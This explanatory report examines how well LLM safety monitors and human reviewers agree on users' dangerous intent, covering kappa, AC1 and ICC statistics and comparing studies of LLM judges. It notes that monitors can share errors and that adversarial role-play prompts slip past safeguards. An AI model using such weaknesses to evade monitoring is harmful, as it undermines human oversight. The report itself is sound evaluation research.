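# How Reliably LLM Monitors and Human Reviewers Agree on Dangerous Intent

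## What dangerous intent means and how agreement about it is measured

Companies that run AI chatbots check their users' conversations for signs that someone is planning to hurt other people. There is far too much text for staff to read, so software screens it first. Some of that software consists of large language models (LLMs), the same kind of system that writes the chatbot's answers. A monitor is an LLM that labels or scores a conversation for dangerous intent. A reviewer is a person who judges flagged conversations as part of a working safety system, and an annotator is a person who labels conversations for a study or a dataset. The obvious way to test a monitor is to compare its labels with people's labels, but this comparison is meaningful only if people agree with one another and the judgments they agree on are right, neither of which can safely be assumed.

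OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT. Automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, scan what users write and do. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the level of risk with structured criteria. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the reviewers as "a small team", and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* portrays a group that cannot keep up with the volume. Few cases lead to a referral, which is a decision to report a user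 to the police or another authority. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company supplied no baseline for that figure.

### Four questions behind one flag

OpenAI's reviewers have to establish whether flagged activity breaks the company's policies "and/or" suggests that the user may carry out an act of violence. That "and/or" joins two different judgments, and the second of them already mixes what the user wants with what the user will do. Before anyone calls the police there is also a decision to make. It helps to pull the whole thing apart into four questions:

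- Policy: does the text break the company's rules?
- Intent: does the user aim to cause serious harm?
- Likelihood: how probable is it that violence follows?
- Disclosure: should the company tell anyone, and whom?

Dangerous intent here means a user's aim to cause serious harm. Identifying it requires a judgment about the user's state of mind, whereas identifying a policy violation requires comparing a text with a written rule. How gruesome a text is does not settle whether the user has this aim. A historian may ask for the details of a massacre, while a man who has decided to kill his neighbour may ask only when the street lights go off. OpenAI similarly lists fictional, historical, political and personal reasons for talking about violence, and concedes that automated systems may pick up signals without "fully capturing intent or nuance".

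Judging how likely someone is to cause harm requires a forecast, because a person can sincerely intend harm and drop the idea within days, or intend it for years without ever having the means. The decision to disclose depends on the facts of the case and on the consequences of being wrong.

An invented conversation shows how the answers can differ. A user has spent three weeks writing a novel with a chatbot. The narrator has lost his job at a distribution warehouse and plans to go back and shoot the people who work there. The user wants the chapters to be accurate and in the first person. The user asks how long the police would take to reach an industrial estate outside a mid-sized town, and sends one scene back because the narrator "would have checked the shift rota first". In the second week, the user mentions having lost a warehouse job in the spring. A few days later, the user says the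 narrator is "what I'd be if I had the nerve". The rest of the conversation is about pacing, the ending, and whether literary agents take on first novels.

Suppose two careful raters, Ines and Tom, read all of it. Ines finds no policy violation, because the rules allow fiction and nothing in the text would work as an instruction. Tom finds a violation, because he considers police response times and shift patterns to be planning information even in a story. Ines marks intent as possible because of the lost job and the remark about nerve. Tom marks it as absent because he thinks people preparing an attack don't worry about literary agents. Both put the chance of violence at roughly one in a thousand, but they disagree about disclosure. Ines thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of several deaths justifies calling the police. Tom replies that a company with that threshold would send officers to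 the homes of about a thousand people for every attacker it found, and that some of those visits would go badly.

None of these answers is careless, but a review form with a single box marked "concerning" would hide the differences between them. If Ines ticks it because she suspects dangerous intent and Tom ticks it because he thinks the user broke a rule, the record shows perfect agreement even though they disagree about nearly everything in the case. A monitor instructed to flag violent planning and a reviewer deciding on a ban may also give different answers without either making an error. An agreement figure is therefore hard to use without the exact question the raters answered. The statistics below work for any of the four questions, but they cannot correct for a form that mixes them.

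### Why rare events make percent agreement look good

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. For example, two reviewers read the same 10,000 conversations and answer the intent question with yes or no. Each flags 100 conversations, 50 that both flag and 50 that the other does not, so neither flags the remaining 9,850. Their percent agreement is (50 + 9,850) / 10,000, or 99.0%.

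The agreement rate is 99% mainly because neither reviewer flagged most of the conversations. Of the 9,900 agreements, 9,850 are on conversations that neither reviewer thought dangerous, presumably including many recipes, essays and pieces of code. Because each reviewer flagged only 100 conversations, they would have agreed on 9,800, or 98.0%, even if they had no flags in common. If they had flagged exactly the same conversations, the rate would have been 100%, only two percentage points higher.

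Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, give the algebra behind this. They split agreement into a part for positive labels and a part for negative ones:

Positive agreement = 2 × (both flag) / (flags by A + flags by B)

Negative agreement = 2 × (neither flags) / (non-flags by A + non-flags by B)

For the two reviewers, positive agreement is 100/200, or 0.50, and negative agreement is 0.995. Percent agreement is the average of the two, weighted by the shares of positive and negative labels. When only 1% of labels are positive, positive agreement gets a weight of 1%, so it could fall to zero with little effect on percent agreement.

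Positive agreement is more informative for a safety team. Here it means that for a flag picked at random, there is a one-in-two chance that the other reviewer flagged the same case. In machine learning, the same quantity is called the F1 score. It treats one rater's labels as the truth and combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the system flags.

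A live system seldom supplies all the counts these formulas need. In the process OpenAI describes, reviewers read conversations that software has already flagged. If they uphold 60 of a monitor's 100 flags, its precision is 60% as judged by the reviewers, but the company still doesn't know what the monitor missed. To estimate the missing counts, someone also has to read a sample of unflagged conversations. When dangerous conversations are rare, that person has to read a great many to find very few.

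### Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa is the usual remedy for agreement that arises by luck. It measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the percent agreement, written as a proportion. Pe is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, but at that rater's own usual rate. Each reviewer flags 1% of conversations, so by chance they would both flag 0.01 × 0.01 of them and both pass over 0.99 × 0.99, which gives Pe = 0.9802. Kappa is then (0.9900 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or 0.495. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend interpreting kappa in terms of disagreement, which is easier to grasp. The reviewers disagree on 1.00% of conversations, about half the 1.98% expected by chance.

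In a balanced research set of 200 conversations, two reviewers might each flag 100, with 75 flagged by both and 75 by neither. Percent agreement is then only 75%. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.50.

| | 10,000 conversations, 100 flags each, 50 shared | 200 conversations, 100 flags each, 75 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 99.0% | 75.0% |
| Kappa | 0.495 | 0.500 |
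| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.495 | 0.501 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| Positive agreement | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Negative agreement | 0.995 | 0.75 |

The first pair of reviewers has much higher percent agreement than the second, although their kappas are equal. But the pair with the balanced set shares three quarters of its flags and the other pair only half, which is a large difference if each flag may lead to a ban or a police visit. Kappa therefore improves on percent agreement but doesn't replace positive agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues advise researchers to report several coefficients and the share of positive labels that each rater gave.

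Kappa has several versions, which define chance agreement differently. The version above is Cohen's. Scott's pi assumes that both raters flag at the same average rate. Another version assumes that both raters toss a fair coin, which makes chance agreement 0.50 whatever the data look like. The reviewers of the 10,000 conversations score 0.98 on that version, compared with 0.495 on Cohen's. A reported kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version it uses.

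Krippendorff's alpha is a further member of the family:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha's expected disagreement is the disagreement between two labels drawn at random, without replacement, from the pooled labels of all raters. With two raters and thousands of items, alpha is practically the same as Scott's pi. Alpha is useful in larger labelling projects because it can handle many annotators, missing labels and ratings on a scale. For example, Cohen's kappa has to be adapted if twelve annotators each label a different part of a dataset, while alpha can be used as it is.

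When there are several raters, one of them can lower the average agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Pairs agree on 73% of recordings on average, with a kappa of 0.45. One obstetrician calls 12 recordings abnormal, while the others each call between 6 and 9 abnormal. Without that obstetrician, average agreement rises to 88% and kappa to 0.75. One reviewer who is quick to see danger could have the same effect on a review team, and the average alone would not show that the team needs to talk to that reviewer rather than write new guidelines.

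### Gwet's AC1 and the argument about chance

Gwet (2008) questions whether kappa treats rare events fairly. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* describes cases in which raters agree on almost everything but the coefficient is near zero. In one example, two raters sort 125 people into "plus" and "minus". They both choose plus for 118 people and disagree on the other 7. Percent agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Gwet considers this absurd and blames the term that corrects for chance agreement.

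The reasoning runs as follows. Agreement by chance can occur only when at least one rater is guessing. Raters who guess would spread their labels evenly over the two categories. If nearly all the labels fall into one category, there was probably little guessing, and so little of the agreement was luck. AC1 keeps the form of kappa and puts this idea in place of the old chance term:

AC1 = (Po − Pg) / (1 − Pg), where Pg = 2p(1 − p)

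Here p is the share of items flagged, averaged over the two raters. For the 10,000 conversations, p is 0.01, Pg is 0.0198, and AC1 is (0.9900 − 0.0198) / (1 − 0.0198), or 0.990. In the balanced set, positives and negatives are equally common, so Pg is 0.50 and AC1 equals kappa. The two coefficients diverge as positives become rare, as they are for every company that looks for violent users.

Vanbelle and colleagues mention other statisticians' objection that 2p(1 − p) is the amount of *disagreement* expected by chance, so AC1 compares observed agreement with the wrong thing. If the two reviewers again share no flags, AC1 is still 0.980, which makes it of little use for judging whether they can find dangerous users. The assumption about guessing also seems doubtful for reviews of dangerous intent. It may hold for a clinician who examines every patient with care, but a reviewer with a long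 queue can mark conversation after conversation as harmless because harmless is the default, and those labels are little evidence of certainty.

Gwet is nevertheless right that kappa moves with the base rate, meaning how common truly dangerous cases are among all the cases considered. Imagine two reviewers who each judge 95% of dangerous conversations correctly and 95% of harmless ones correctly, and who make their errors independently. By Gwet's formulas they agree on 90.5% of conversations whatever the base rate. If half the conversations are dangerous, their kappa is 0.81. If one in a hundred is dangerous, their kappa is 0.14, though the reviewers are exactly as good as before. (AC1 goes the other way, from 0.81 to 0.89.)

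Gwet calls this a defect, but it also reflects real disagreement between the reviewers. Out of 10,000 conversations with 100 dangerous ones, each of these reviewers flags about 590, of which 95 are dangerous and 495 are not. They have only about 115 flags in common. Although both are skilled, they mostly flag different conversations, and a low kappa describes that fairly. Vanbelle and colleagues explain the effect by treating kappa as a measure of how well raters can tell cases apart within a particular population, which is harder when nearly all the cases are alike. A kappa from a research set in which half the conversations are dangerous should therefore not be expected to hold for a live stream of ordinary chats.

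### What counts as good agreement

Papers on labelling often describe kappa values in words, nearly always using the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). The scale calls values below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and 0.81 to 1.00 almost perfect. Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified patients' records by how certain they were that the patient had multiple sclerosis. They did not argue that a kappa of 0.61 makes labels safe for any use for which 0.60 would be too low.

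*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints the scale next to a version by the statistician Douglas Altman, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "good" and anything up to 0.20 is "poor", and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. Vanbelle and colleagues advise against such tables altogether, partly because a level of agreement that is adequate for heart-rate readings in recreational runners may be too low for medicine. They also object that people apply the scale to coefficients it was not designed for. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same judgments were "moderate" by one formula and "substantial" by the other. For the 10,000 conversations the gap is wider, from "moderate" to "almost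 perfect".

Their last reason is that verbal labels don't reflect statistical uncertainty. For the five obstetricians, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.45 runs from 0.22 to 0.67, or from "fair" to "substantial". Studies of dangerous intent can have this problem even when their samples are large. In the example with 10,000 conversations, nearly all the information about whether the reviewers find the same dangerous users comes from the 150 that at least one of them flagged.

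At a kappa of about 0.5, half of the conversations that each of the two reviewers flags would not have been flagged by the other. That may be tolerable if a flag only sends a conversation to a second reader. But if a flag leads straight to a police referral, whether a large share of the users are reported depends on which reviewer opened the file.

### When raters give scores instead of labels

Monitors often produce a score, say from 0 to 100, and clinicians who assess violence often rate risk on a scale. Kappa in its simple form needs categories. For scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe in general terms as a ratio:

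ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

The variance of interest is the part of the spread in scores that comes from real differences between cases. The unwanted part comes from the raters and noise. If the two parts are equal, the ICC is 0.5.

The absolute-agreement ICC counts a constant difference between raters as disagreement, while the consistency ICC ignores it. Suppose that real differences between conversations contribute 60 units of variance, some raters' habit of scoring higher than others contributes 20, and random error contributes 20. The absolute-agreement ICC is 60/100, or 0.60. The consistency ICC leaves the habit out of the denominator and is 60/80, or 0.75. If a company only wants to read the worst cases first, consistency may be enough, because a harsh rater and a lenient one can still put the cases in the same order. If it acts on every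 score above 80, it needs absolute agreement, because the harsh rater will trigger more actions than the lenient one. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both ICCs when raters differ systematically.

Like kappa, the ICC depends on who is in the sample. When a monitor removes the plainly harmless conversations, the ones that reach reviewers are more alike. If the real variance among the conversations shrinks from 60 units to 20 and the raters stay the same, the absolute-agreement ICC drops from 0.60 to 0.33. Reviewers who see only flagged conversations may therefore look less reliable than annotators who label a broad mixture, even if they are no worse at the job. The two measures behave alike because, as Vanbelle and colleagues note, Cohen's kappa is very close to an ICC for yes-or-no labels and reasonably large samples.

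### Reliability and validity

All of these numbers measure reliability, the extent to which raters agree, rather than validity, which is whether they are right. *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* makes the same distinction between comparing classifiers with each other, which gives a reliability coefficient, and comparing them with the ground truth, which gives accuracy. Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. Two reviewers trained to believe that first-person violent fiction always signals intent would both flag the warehouse novelist, along with every other novelist of the kind, and their kappa could be 1. Similarly, two monitors that run on the same underlying model may agree because they share the same mistakes.

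If a yes-or-no question has one correct answer and two raters disagree, one of them is wrong. The reviewers who disagreed about 100 of their 10,000 conversations therefore made at least 100 errors between them. They may have made many more, since both can be wrong about the same conversation. If people also produced the reference labels that researchers use to score a monitor, often called ground truth, those labels include any errors those people made.

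Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, object to kappa because it counts every departure from a single assumed objective truth as an error. In three hate speech datasets, they found average kappas between pairs of human annotators ranging from 0.50 to 0.78. They argue that part of the disagreement reflects legitimate differences in how people read a message, because cultural background and context shape what someone finds hateful.

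How well this applies to dangerous intent depends on which of the four questions the raters are answering. It applies fairly well to policy, at least where a rule is vague, and better still to disclosure, since Ines and Tom could share every fact and still weigh a needless police visit differently. It applies poorly to intent, because a rater's background does not change whether the novelist means to attack the warehouse, does not mean to, or is undecided. When raters disagree about intent, the more likely explanation is that the text does not contain enough information to settle the question.

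The four questions also differ in how anyone could check an answer. For policy, the company can give an authoritative reading of its own rule. For intent, the evidence mostly lies outside the conversation, in a confession, a purchase or what the police find at someone's home. One person's behavior cannot confirm or refute a forecast of one in a thousand, so checking it would mean following thousands of people with the same rating and counting the violent acts, allowing for any that a ban or a police visit prevented. For disclosure, counting outcomes is not enough, because the answer also depends on how much weight to give each kind of mistake. Mistaken bans are also easier to discover than mistaken dismissals, because OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, while a user whose conversation two reviewers have wrongly dismissed has no reason to complain.

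## Experiments that compare LLM labels with human labels

Researchers have compared LLM and human judgments of chatbot safety since at least 2024, when Movva, Koh and Pierson published *Annotation alignment*. Many comparisons with newer models have followed. Most of them look at whether a chatbot's reply was harmful, rather than whether the user meant harm. These can differ, because a chatbot may respond harmlessly, by refusing, to a user who is planning an attack, or give dangerous advice to someone who only wanted reassurance. Only a few experiments have people judge what the user was trying to do, and they define intent more broadly than a company would need when deciding whether to call the police.

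### Inferring intent from a single prompt

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked six university students to infer users' intent from their prompts alone. The resulting dataset, AIMS, contains 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing collection of safe and harmful requests. To select hard prompts, the researchers trained three classifiers on one part of the collection and kept prompts from the rest that the classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning that they used role play or a similar kind of disguise that people use to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

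For each prompt, a student wrote one sentence about the user's goal and rated the harm on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The median time was 57 seconds. Two or more students rated 225 of the prompts. After the researchers merged the four ratings into safe and harmful, the kappa between students was 0.55. Hard cases lower this figure, but students could also set aside prompts that they found nonsensical or too ambiguous, or didn't want to label. The researchers dropped 11.4% of the annotations, mostly for these reasons, which probably raised the kappa by removing some of the cases that students were most likely to disagree on.

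The kappa measures agreement on the harm label, and AIMS counts much more than dangerous intent as a harmful goal. For example, one prompt asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back. Its annotated intent is to get ways to insult someone, and its label is "completely harmful". Under the guidelines, students were also not to speculate about motives beyond what the text supported, so "intent" here means roughly the output the user wants. For the warehouse novelist, that would be a realistic chapter, and annotators might never consider whether the user means to attack the warehouse.

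Ferrao and colleagues attribute WildGuardMix's original labels to automated labelers. The students' labels matched these on 72.5% of prompts. The students labeled 15.2% of prompts harmful where the original label was "safe", and did the reverse on 12.3%. Labels changed from safe to harmful on 18.7% of adversarial prompts, compared with 7.0% of plain ones. Ferrao and colleagues take this as a sign that automated labelers miss disguised harm more often than people do. That is plausible, but it assumes that the students were right, and they agreed only moderately with one another.

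A smaller experiment in the same study tested whether a model can tell if two descriptions of a user's intent match. The researchers gave Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, 100 prompts, each with a human-written intent and a machine-written one. Two people, one of them a domain expert, judged the same pairs without seeing the model's answers. When asked only whether the machine-written intent was a bad match, the two people agreed on 80% of pairs (kappa 0.60). Gemma agreed with the expert on 74% (kappa 0.48) and with the other person on 66% (kappa 0.32). When the raters had to choose among good, decent and bad matches, agreement between the two people fell to 66%, and Gemma's agreement with the non-expert fell to 51%. These disagreements were about whether the two descriptions matched, not about which one was correct.

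How closely a model matches reference labels also depends on the material. Ferrao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, without special training, on five benchmarks of safe and harmful prompts. Its F1 score was 0.92 on XSTest, which tests whether models overreact to innocent prompts, but 0.68 on ToxicChat, which comes from real users' conversations with chatbots and looks more like what a monitor has to read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.86 and 0.67 on the same two benchmarks.

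### The same rulebook for people and models

If people and models disagree because they understand a category differently, a more precise definition should help. Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested this in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, using very long definitions that they call constitutions. The one for harassment has over 300 lines of required elements, exclusions and worked examples. They concluded that models apply these documents more consistently than people do. Both researchers work at Cisco, which has a stake in this conclusion because it sells AI security systems that depend on such labels.

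The study's design addresses dangerous intent more directly than most. Each constitution has one label for intent, "an attempt to cause or obtain harm", and a separate one for harmful content, and raters apply both to the whole conversation. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker gets the intent label even if the chatbot refuses. But a user can try to obtain harmful material without planning to hurt anyone, and the experiment covers only harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, so nobody in the study judged whether a user was preparing an act of violence.

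Four annotators read the constitutions and labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests. Berlin and Swanda then compared three of those annotators with three frontier models of the time, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, which read the same documents. They counted the conversations on which the three raters did not all give the same intent label:

| Category | Splits per 1,000 conversations, three people | Splits per 1,000 conversations, three models |
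|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The models were unanimous more often than the people in every category. But the sample had only 392 conversations, and on harassment the people disagreed among themselves in about 17 of them and the models in about 15, which is hardly a difference. The gap was much larger on non-violent crime, where the people disagreed in roughly 118 conversations and the models in roughly 33.

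A single rule may account for most of that gap. The constitution for non-violent crime covers piracy, but Berlin and Swanda report that only one of the four annotators flagged a question about how to download a copyrighted film for free, along with 100 similar cases. If that annotator was among the three in the comparison, piracy alone produced most of the 118 splits. The user's intent is clear in such requests, and the annotators differed over whether it counts as a crime under the label, so this is largely a disagreement about policy. When Berlin and Swanda reviewed the 91 cases in which the human and model majorities differed, they also attributed much of the disagreement to annotators who did not follow the constitution.

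Disagreement between definitions could be larger still. GPT-5.4 labelled the same conversations under six definitions of non-violent crime, including four published by other organisations, and its labels differed between definitions at rates from 209 to 587 per 1,000. Changing the definition can therefore make one model's labels differ more often than three people's labels differ from one another.

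Models can also all agree with each other and still disagree with people. The first version of the harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. Models using it to label HarmBench had an F1 of 0.47 and missed 65% of the harassment cases, many of them requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 missed cases as harassment. After several rounds of revision to the constitution, F1 rose to 0.65, but the models still missed 48% of the cases.

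In their introduction, Berlin and Swanda write that labels from models with a constitution came closer to "human expert adjudication" than labels from any shorter definition. They give no separate set of expert labels to support this. Instead, they compare the models' labels with those of the four annotators, whose labels for non-violent crime were indeed closest to the ones GPT-5.4 produced with the constitution. But they also criticise these annotators for replacing the written rules with intuition, which makes it hard to treat the annotators' labels as the standard for the models.

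Berlin and Swanda also tested the models on WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations, this time without human labels. For each category, they drew 200 conversations that an automated pipeline had flagged and 1,000 that were probably harmless, and weighted the results to reflect normal traffic. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent in 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, and in 1.0 when given the constitution. For GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.4.

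These reductions are impressive, but a rate per 1,000 conversations has the same weakness as percent agreement when harm is rare. In the weighting for harassment, only 8.8 of every 1,000 conversations are flagged. If all the remaining disagreements were among those, GPT-5.4 and Opus still disagreed about roughly one flagged conversation in nine. Berlin and Swanda do not report positive agreement, and they caution that some categories had few positive cases, as few as 16 for harassment under the constitution.

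### Judging replies

Studies of replies usually test an LLM judge, a model that grades other models' output. They are useful for designing monitors because reply harm and user intent raise some of the same problems of wording, context and class balance. But their results do not measure how well a model recognises dangerous users.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) used GPT-5.1 to judge whether chatbots had given unsafe answers to malicious requests. Three human experts also labelled a random sample of 100 answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts' majority vote on 90% of them (95% confidence interval 83% to 95%), while pairs of experts agreed on 82%. This comparison favours the model somewhat, because a majority vote is usually less noisy than one person's label. Golchin and Wetter did not report kappa, explaining that most answers fell into one class. But with such a sample,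 percent agreement can be high even if the judge often mislabels answers in the smaller class, so a reader would need the counts for each class to know how well it recognised them.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can agree with human experts on most cases even when agreement corrected for chance is low. The researchers simulated counselling sessions in which one model played a client and another the counsellor. GPT-4o-mini rated the harm in the counsellor's behaviour from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 2 or more as harmful. Two domain experts independently gave yes-or-no verdicts on 100 of these dialogues. Excluding dialogues on which the expert was neutral, the model agreed with one expert on 86.8% and with the other on 80.0%. Agreement was 77.9% when only the dialogues that both experts called harmful were treated as harmful. The three kappas,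 which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.33, 0.39 and 0.34.

The counts here are calculated from the published precision and recall. The first expert considered 82 of 91 dialogues harmful, and the model flagged 75 of those. The model agreed with the expert on 4 of the 9 remaining dialogues, which the expert considered harmless. The second expert considered 23 of 90 dialogues harmless, and the model agreed on 9. Lee and colleagues describe the alignment as strong, and the model did find most of the dialogues the experts considered harmful. But it was poor at recognising harmless counselling, which the published percentages barely show. Flagging harmless dialogues would matter a great deal to a company that bans or reports users based on flags.

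Other studies of replies report higher kappas. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators judged whether replies broke particular rules about a chatbot's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with individual annotators on 86.7% of judgments (kappa 0.71), and pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). Both figures measure agreement with one person, which makes this comparison fairer than one with a majority vote, but it rests on only 90 cases. *IndicSafe* (2026) used 18 bilingual annotators and a sample of 3,000 replies in South Asian languages. The human labels distinguished safe replies, unsafe replies, ambiguous replies and refusals, and GPT-4o's average kappa with them was 0.64.

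The highest figure comes from *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text. GPT-4o's labels for the harm level of test items matched the majority of human annotators 93.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. The lowest figures come from *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), in which LLM judges matched human raters on 62% to 71% of replies overall. All the judges fell below 60% on self-harm, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. Self-harm conversations may be harder to judge because the right reply depends so much on who is asking and why.

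Much of this spread probably comes from the share of clear cases in each sample. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) offers some evidence, although it concerns the general quality of replies. Five people rated every turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. On those turns, an LLM judge's yes-or-no verdict matched theirs 93% of the time, but it did worse on turns where the people agreed less. A benchmark full of blatant requests therefore tends to make both people and models look reliable. Reviewers in a working safety system spend most of their effort on conversations like the warehouse novelist's, and a high average from clear cases is weak evidence of reliability on those conversations.

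### Conversations with many turns

A single prompt rarely contains what a reviewer would want to know about a user. In the novelist's conversation, the lost job and the remark about nerve came up days apart, and each means little without the other. Some recent studies have people and models label longer exchanges.

For *AICompanionBench* (2026), one trained annotator sorted 2,123 conversations with AI companions into nine categories, eight of which covered unsafe interactions. Six open models from the Llama and Qwen families labelled the same conversations. The kappa between the models' predictions and the annotator's first labels was 0.59. The annotator then reviewed the labels with the models' answers as a reference, and the revised labels became the ground truth.

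A second look can correct real mistakes, but it also makes the labels less independent of the models. If the annotator had missed 50 unsafe conversations that the models flagged, the revision would probably have corrected many of those labels. If the models had missed the same 50, nothing would have prompted the annotator to reconsider. Any later test of similar models against these labels will count the corrections in the models' favour and will not detect the shared errors. An LLM had also screened the conversations beforehand to find potentially unsafe ones, so unsafe conversations it did not flag may never have reached the annotator. Because there was only one annotator, the 0.59 cannot be compared with a figure for agreement between humans.

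*TRACE* (2026) reports much closer agreement on multi-turn adversarial conversations. Two graduate students followed a detailed scheme to label each conversation with a list of cues, several scores and an action. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was at least 0.89 on the scores, and their agreement on the action was 0.92. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with each student on the scores and the action was between 0.81 and 0.89. Agreement on the cues was measured as the number that both raters named divided by the number that either named. It was 0.71 between the two students, 0.74 between Claude and one student, and 0.69 between Claude and the other.

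The students had trained on the task and discussed it before they started, which probably explains part of the difference from AIMS and AICompanionBench. Their results suggest that raters can agree well on long conversations if they look for defined features and understand those features the same way. The model agreed with the human raters slightly less than they agreed with each other, on both the scores and the action. Agreement this high is stronger evidence that the scheme is clear than that the scores capture what users were planning.

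### Models that check other models

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so one alternative is to have a second model check the first. *Scalable Threat Detection in Customer Interactions Using LLMs and LLM-as-Judge Framework* (Presto, 2026) describes such a design for Southern California Edison, an electricity company whose contact centre handles around 10,000 calls a day. An LLM reads the transcript of each call and gives the call a threat score from 0 to 100. It also writes a neutral summary and a summary of anything threatening. Other LLMs then rate the threat from the summaries, without seeing the original score.

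The system addresses a question close to dangerous intent, since some callers threaten staff. But its evaluation defines "accuracy" as agreement between the first model and the judges. The article's agreement figures are simulated, so they aren't evidence of how the system performs. Presto also mentions a manual review of sampled calls that found about 93% accuracy, but doesn't describe how people carried it out. It also mentions a set of 200 to 500 transcripts, each labeled by two experts, but gives no results for it.

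A caller might calmly mention knowing what time the repair crew leaves the depot. If the first model classifies this as a scheduling question, it gives a low score and writes in its summary that the customer asked about crew times. That summary contains no threat, so a judge model that reads only the summary also gives a low rating. The two ratings agree, even though the caller may have been threatening the crew. Giving the judge the full transcript would remove one source of shared error, but if both models learned from similar text to treat polite callers as harmless, the judge could still make the same mistake.

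Two monitors can agree more often even as the labels they agree on become less reliable. Suppose each monitor is right on 90% of conversations. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%, and 98.8% of the labels they agree on are correct. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every conversation, but only 90% of those labels are correct. You cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether the monitors' errors are independent or shared.

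Some evidence suggests that real models fall somewhere in between. Berlin and Swanda used models from different vendors because models from the same family share biases, but they acknowledge that models of the same generation may share biases too. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that LLM judges react to features that should not matter, such as an apologetic tone or extra length. If several judges share such a weakness, they will agree on the same wrong labels. Disagreement is more useful than agreement because it always shows that at least one judge is wrong.

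By that standard, current practice leaves plenty to worry about. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models sort users' queries as safe, dual-use or unsafe. They used 300 queries that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions such as hiring, and 56 about violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. Dual-use queries are the ones in which the user's intent matters most, because the same answer could serve a harmless purpose or a harmful one. The table gives the percentage of English queries that each model put into the first two groups:

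| Judge | Advice and decisions: safe | Advice and decisions: dual-use | Violence and crime: safe | Violence and crime: dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 29 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73 | 14 | 2 | 20 |
| Command-A | 75 | 24 | 0 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 16 | 7 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13 | 59 | 0 | 6 |

The models mostly agree that queries about violence and crime are not safe. They differ much more over which of these queries could have an innocent purpose, with Llama labeling them dual-use about six times as often as Gemma. The table may understate the disagreement, because two models with the same percentage can pick different queries. Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no human labels, so the study cannot establish which model comes closest to a sensible answer. The labels also describe only the query, not the aims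 of the person behind it.

The same six models judged whether GPT-4o-mini's replies to the queries were safe. They gave the same verdict 92% of the time on violence and crime, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. They agreed 74% of the time on advice and decisions, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Individual judges also sometimes changed their verdicts when the researchers reworded a reply without changing its substance. Command-A repeated its verdict 98% of the time, but its alpha was 0.08 because it called nearly everything safe.

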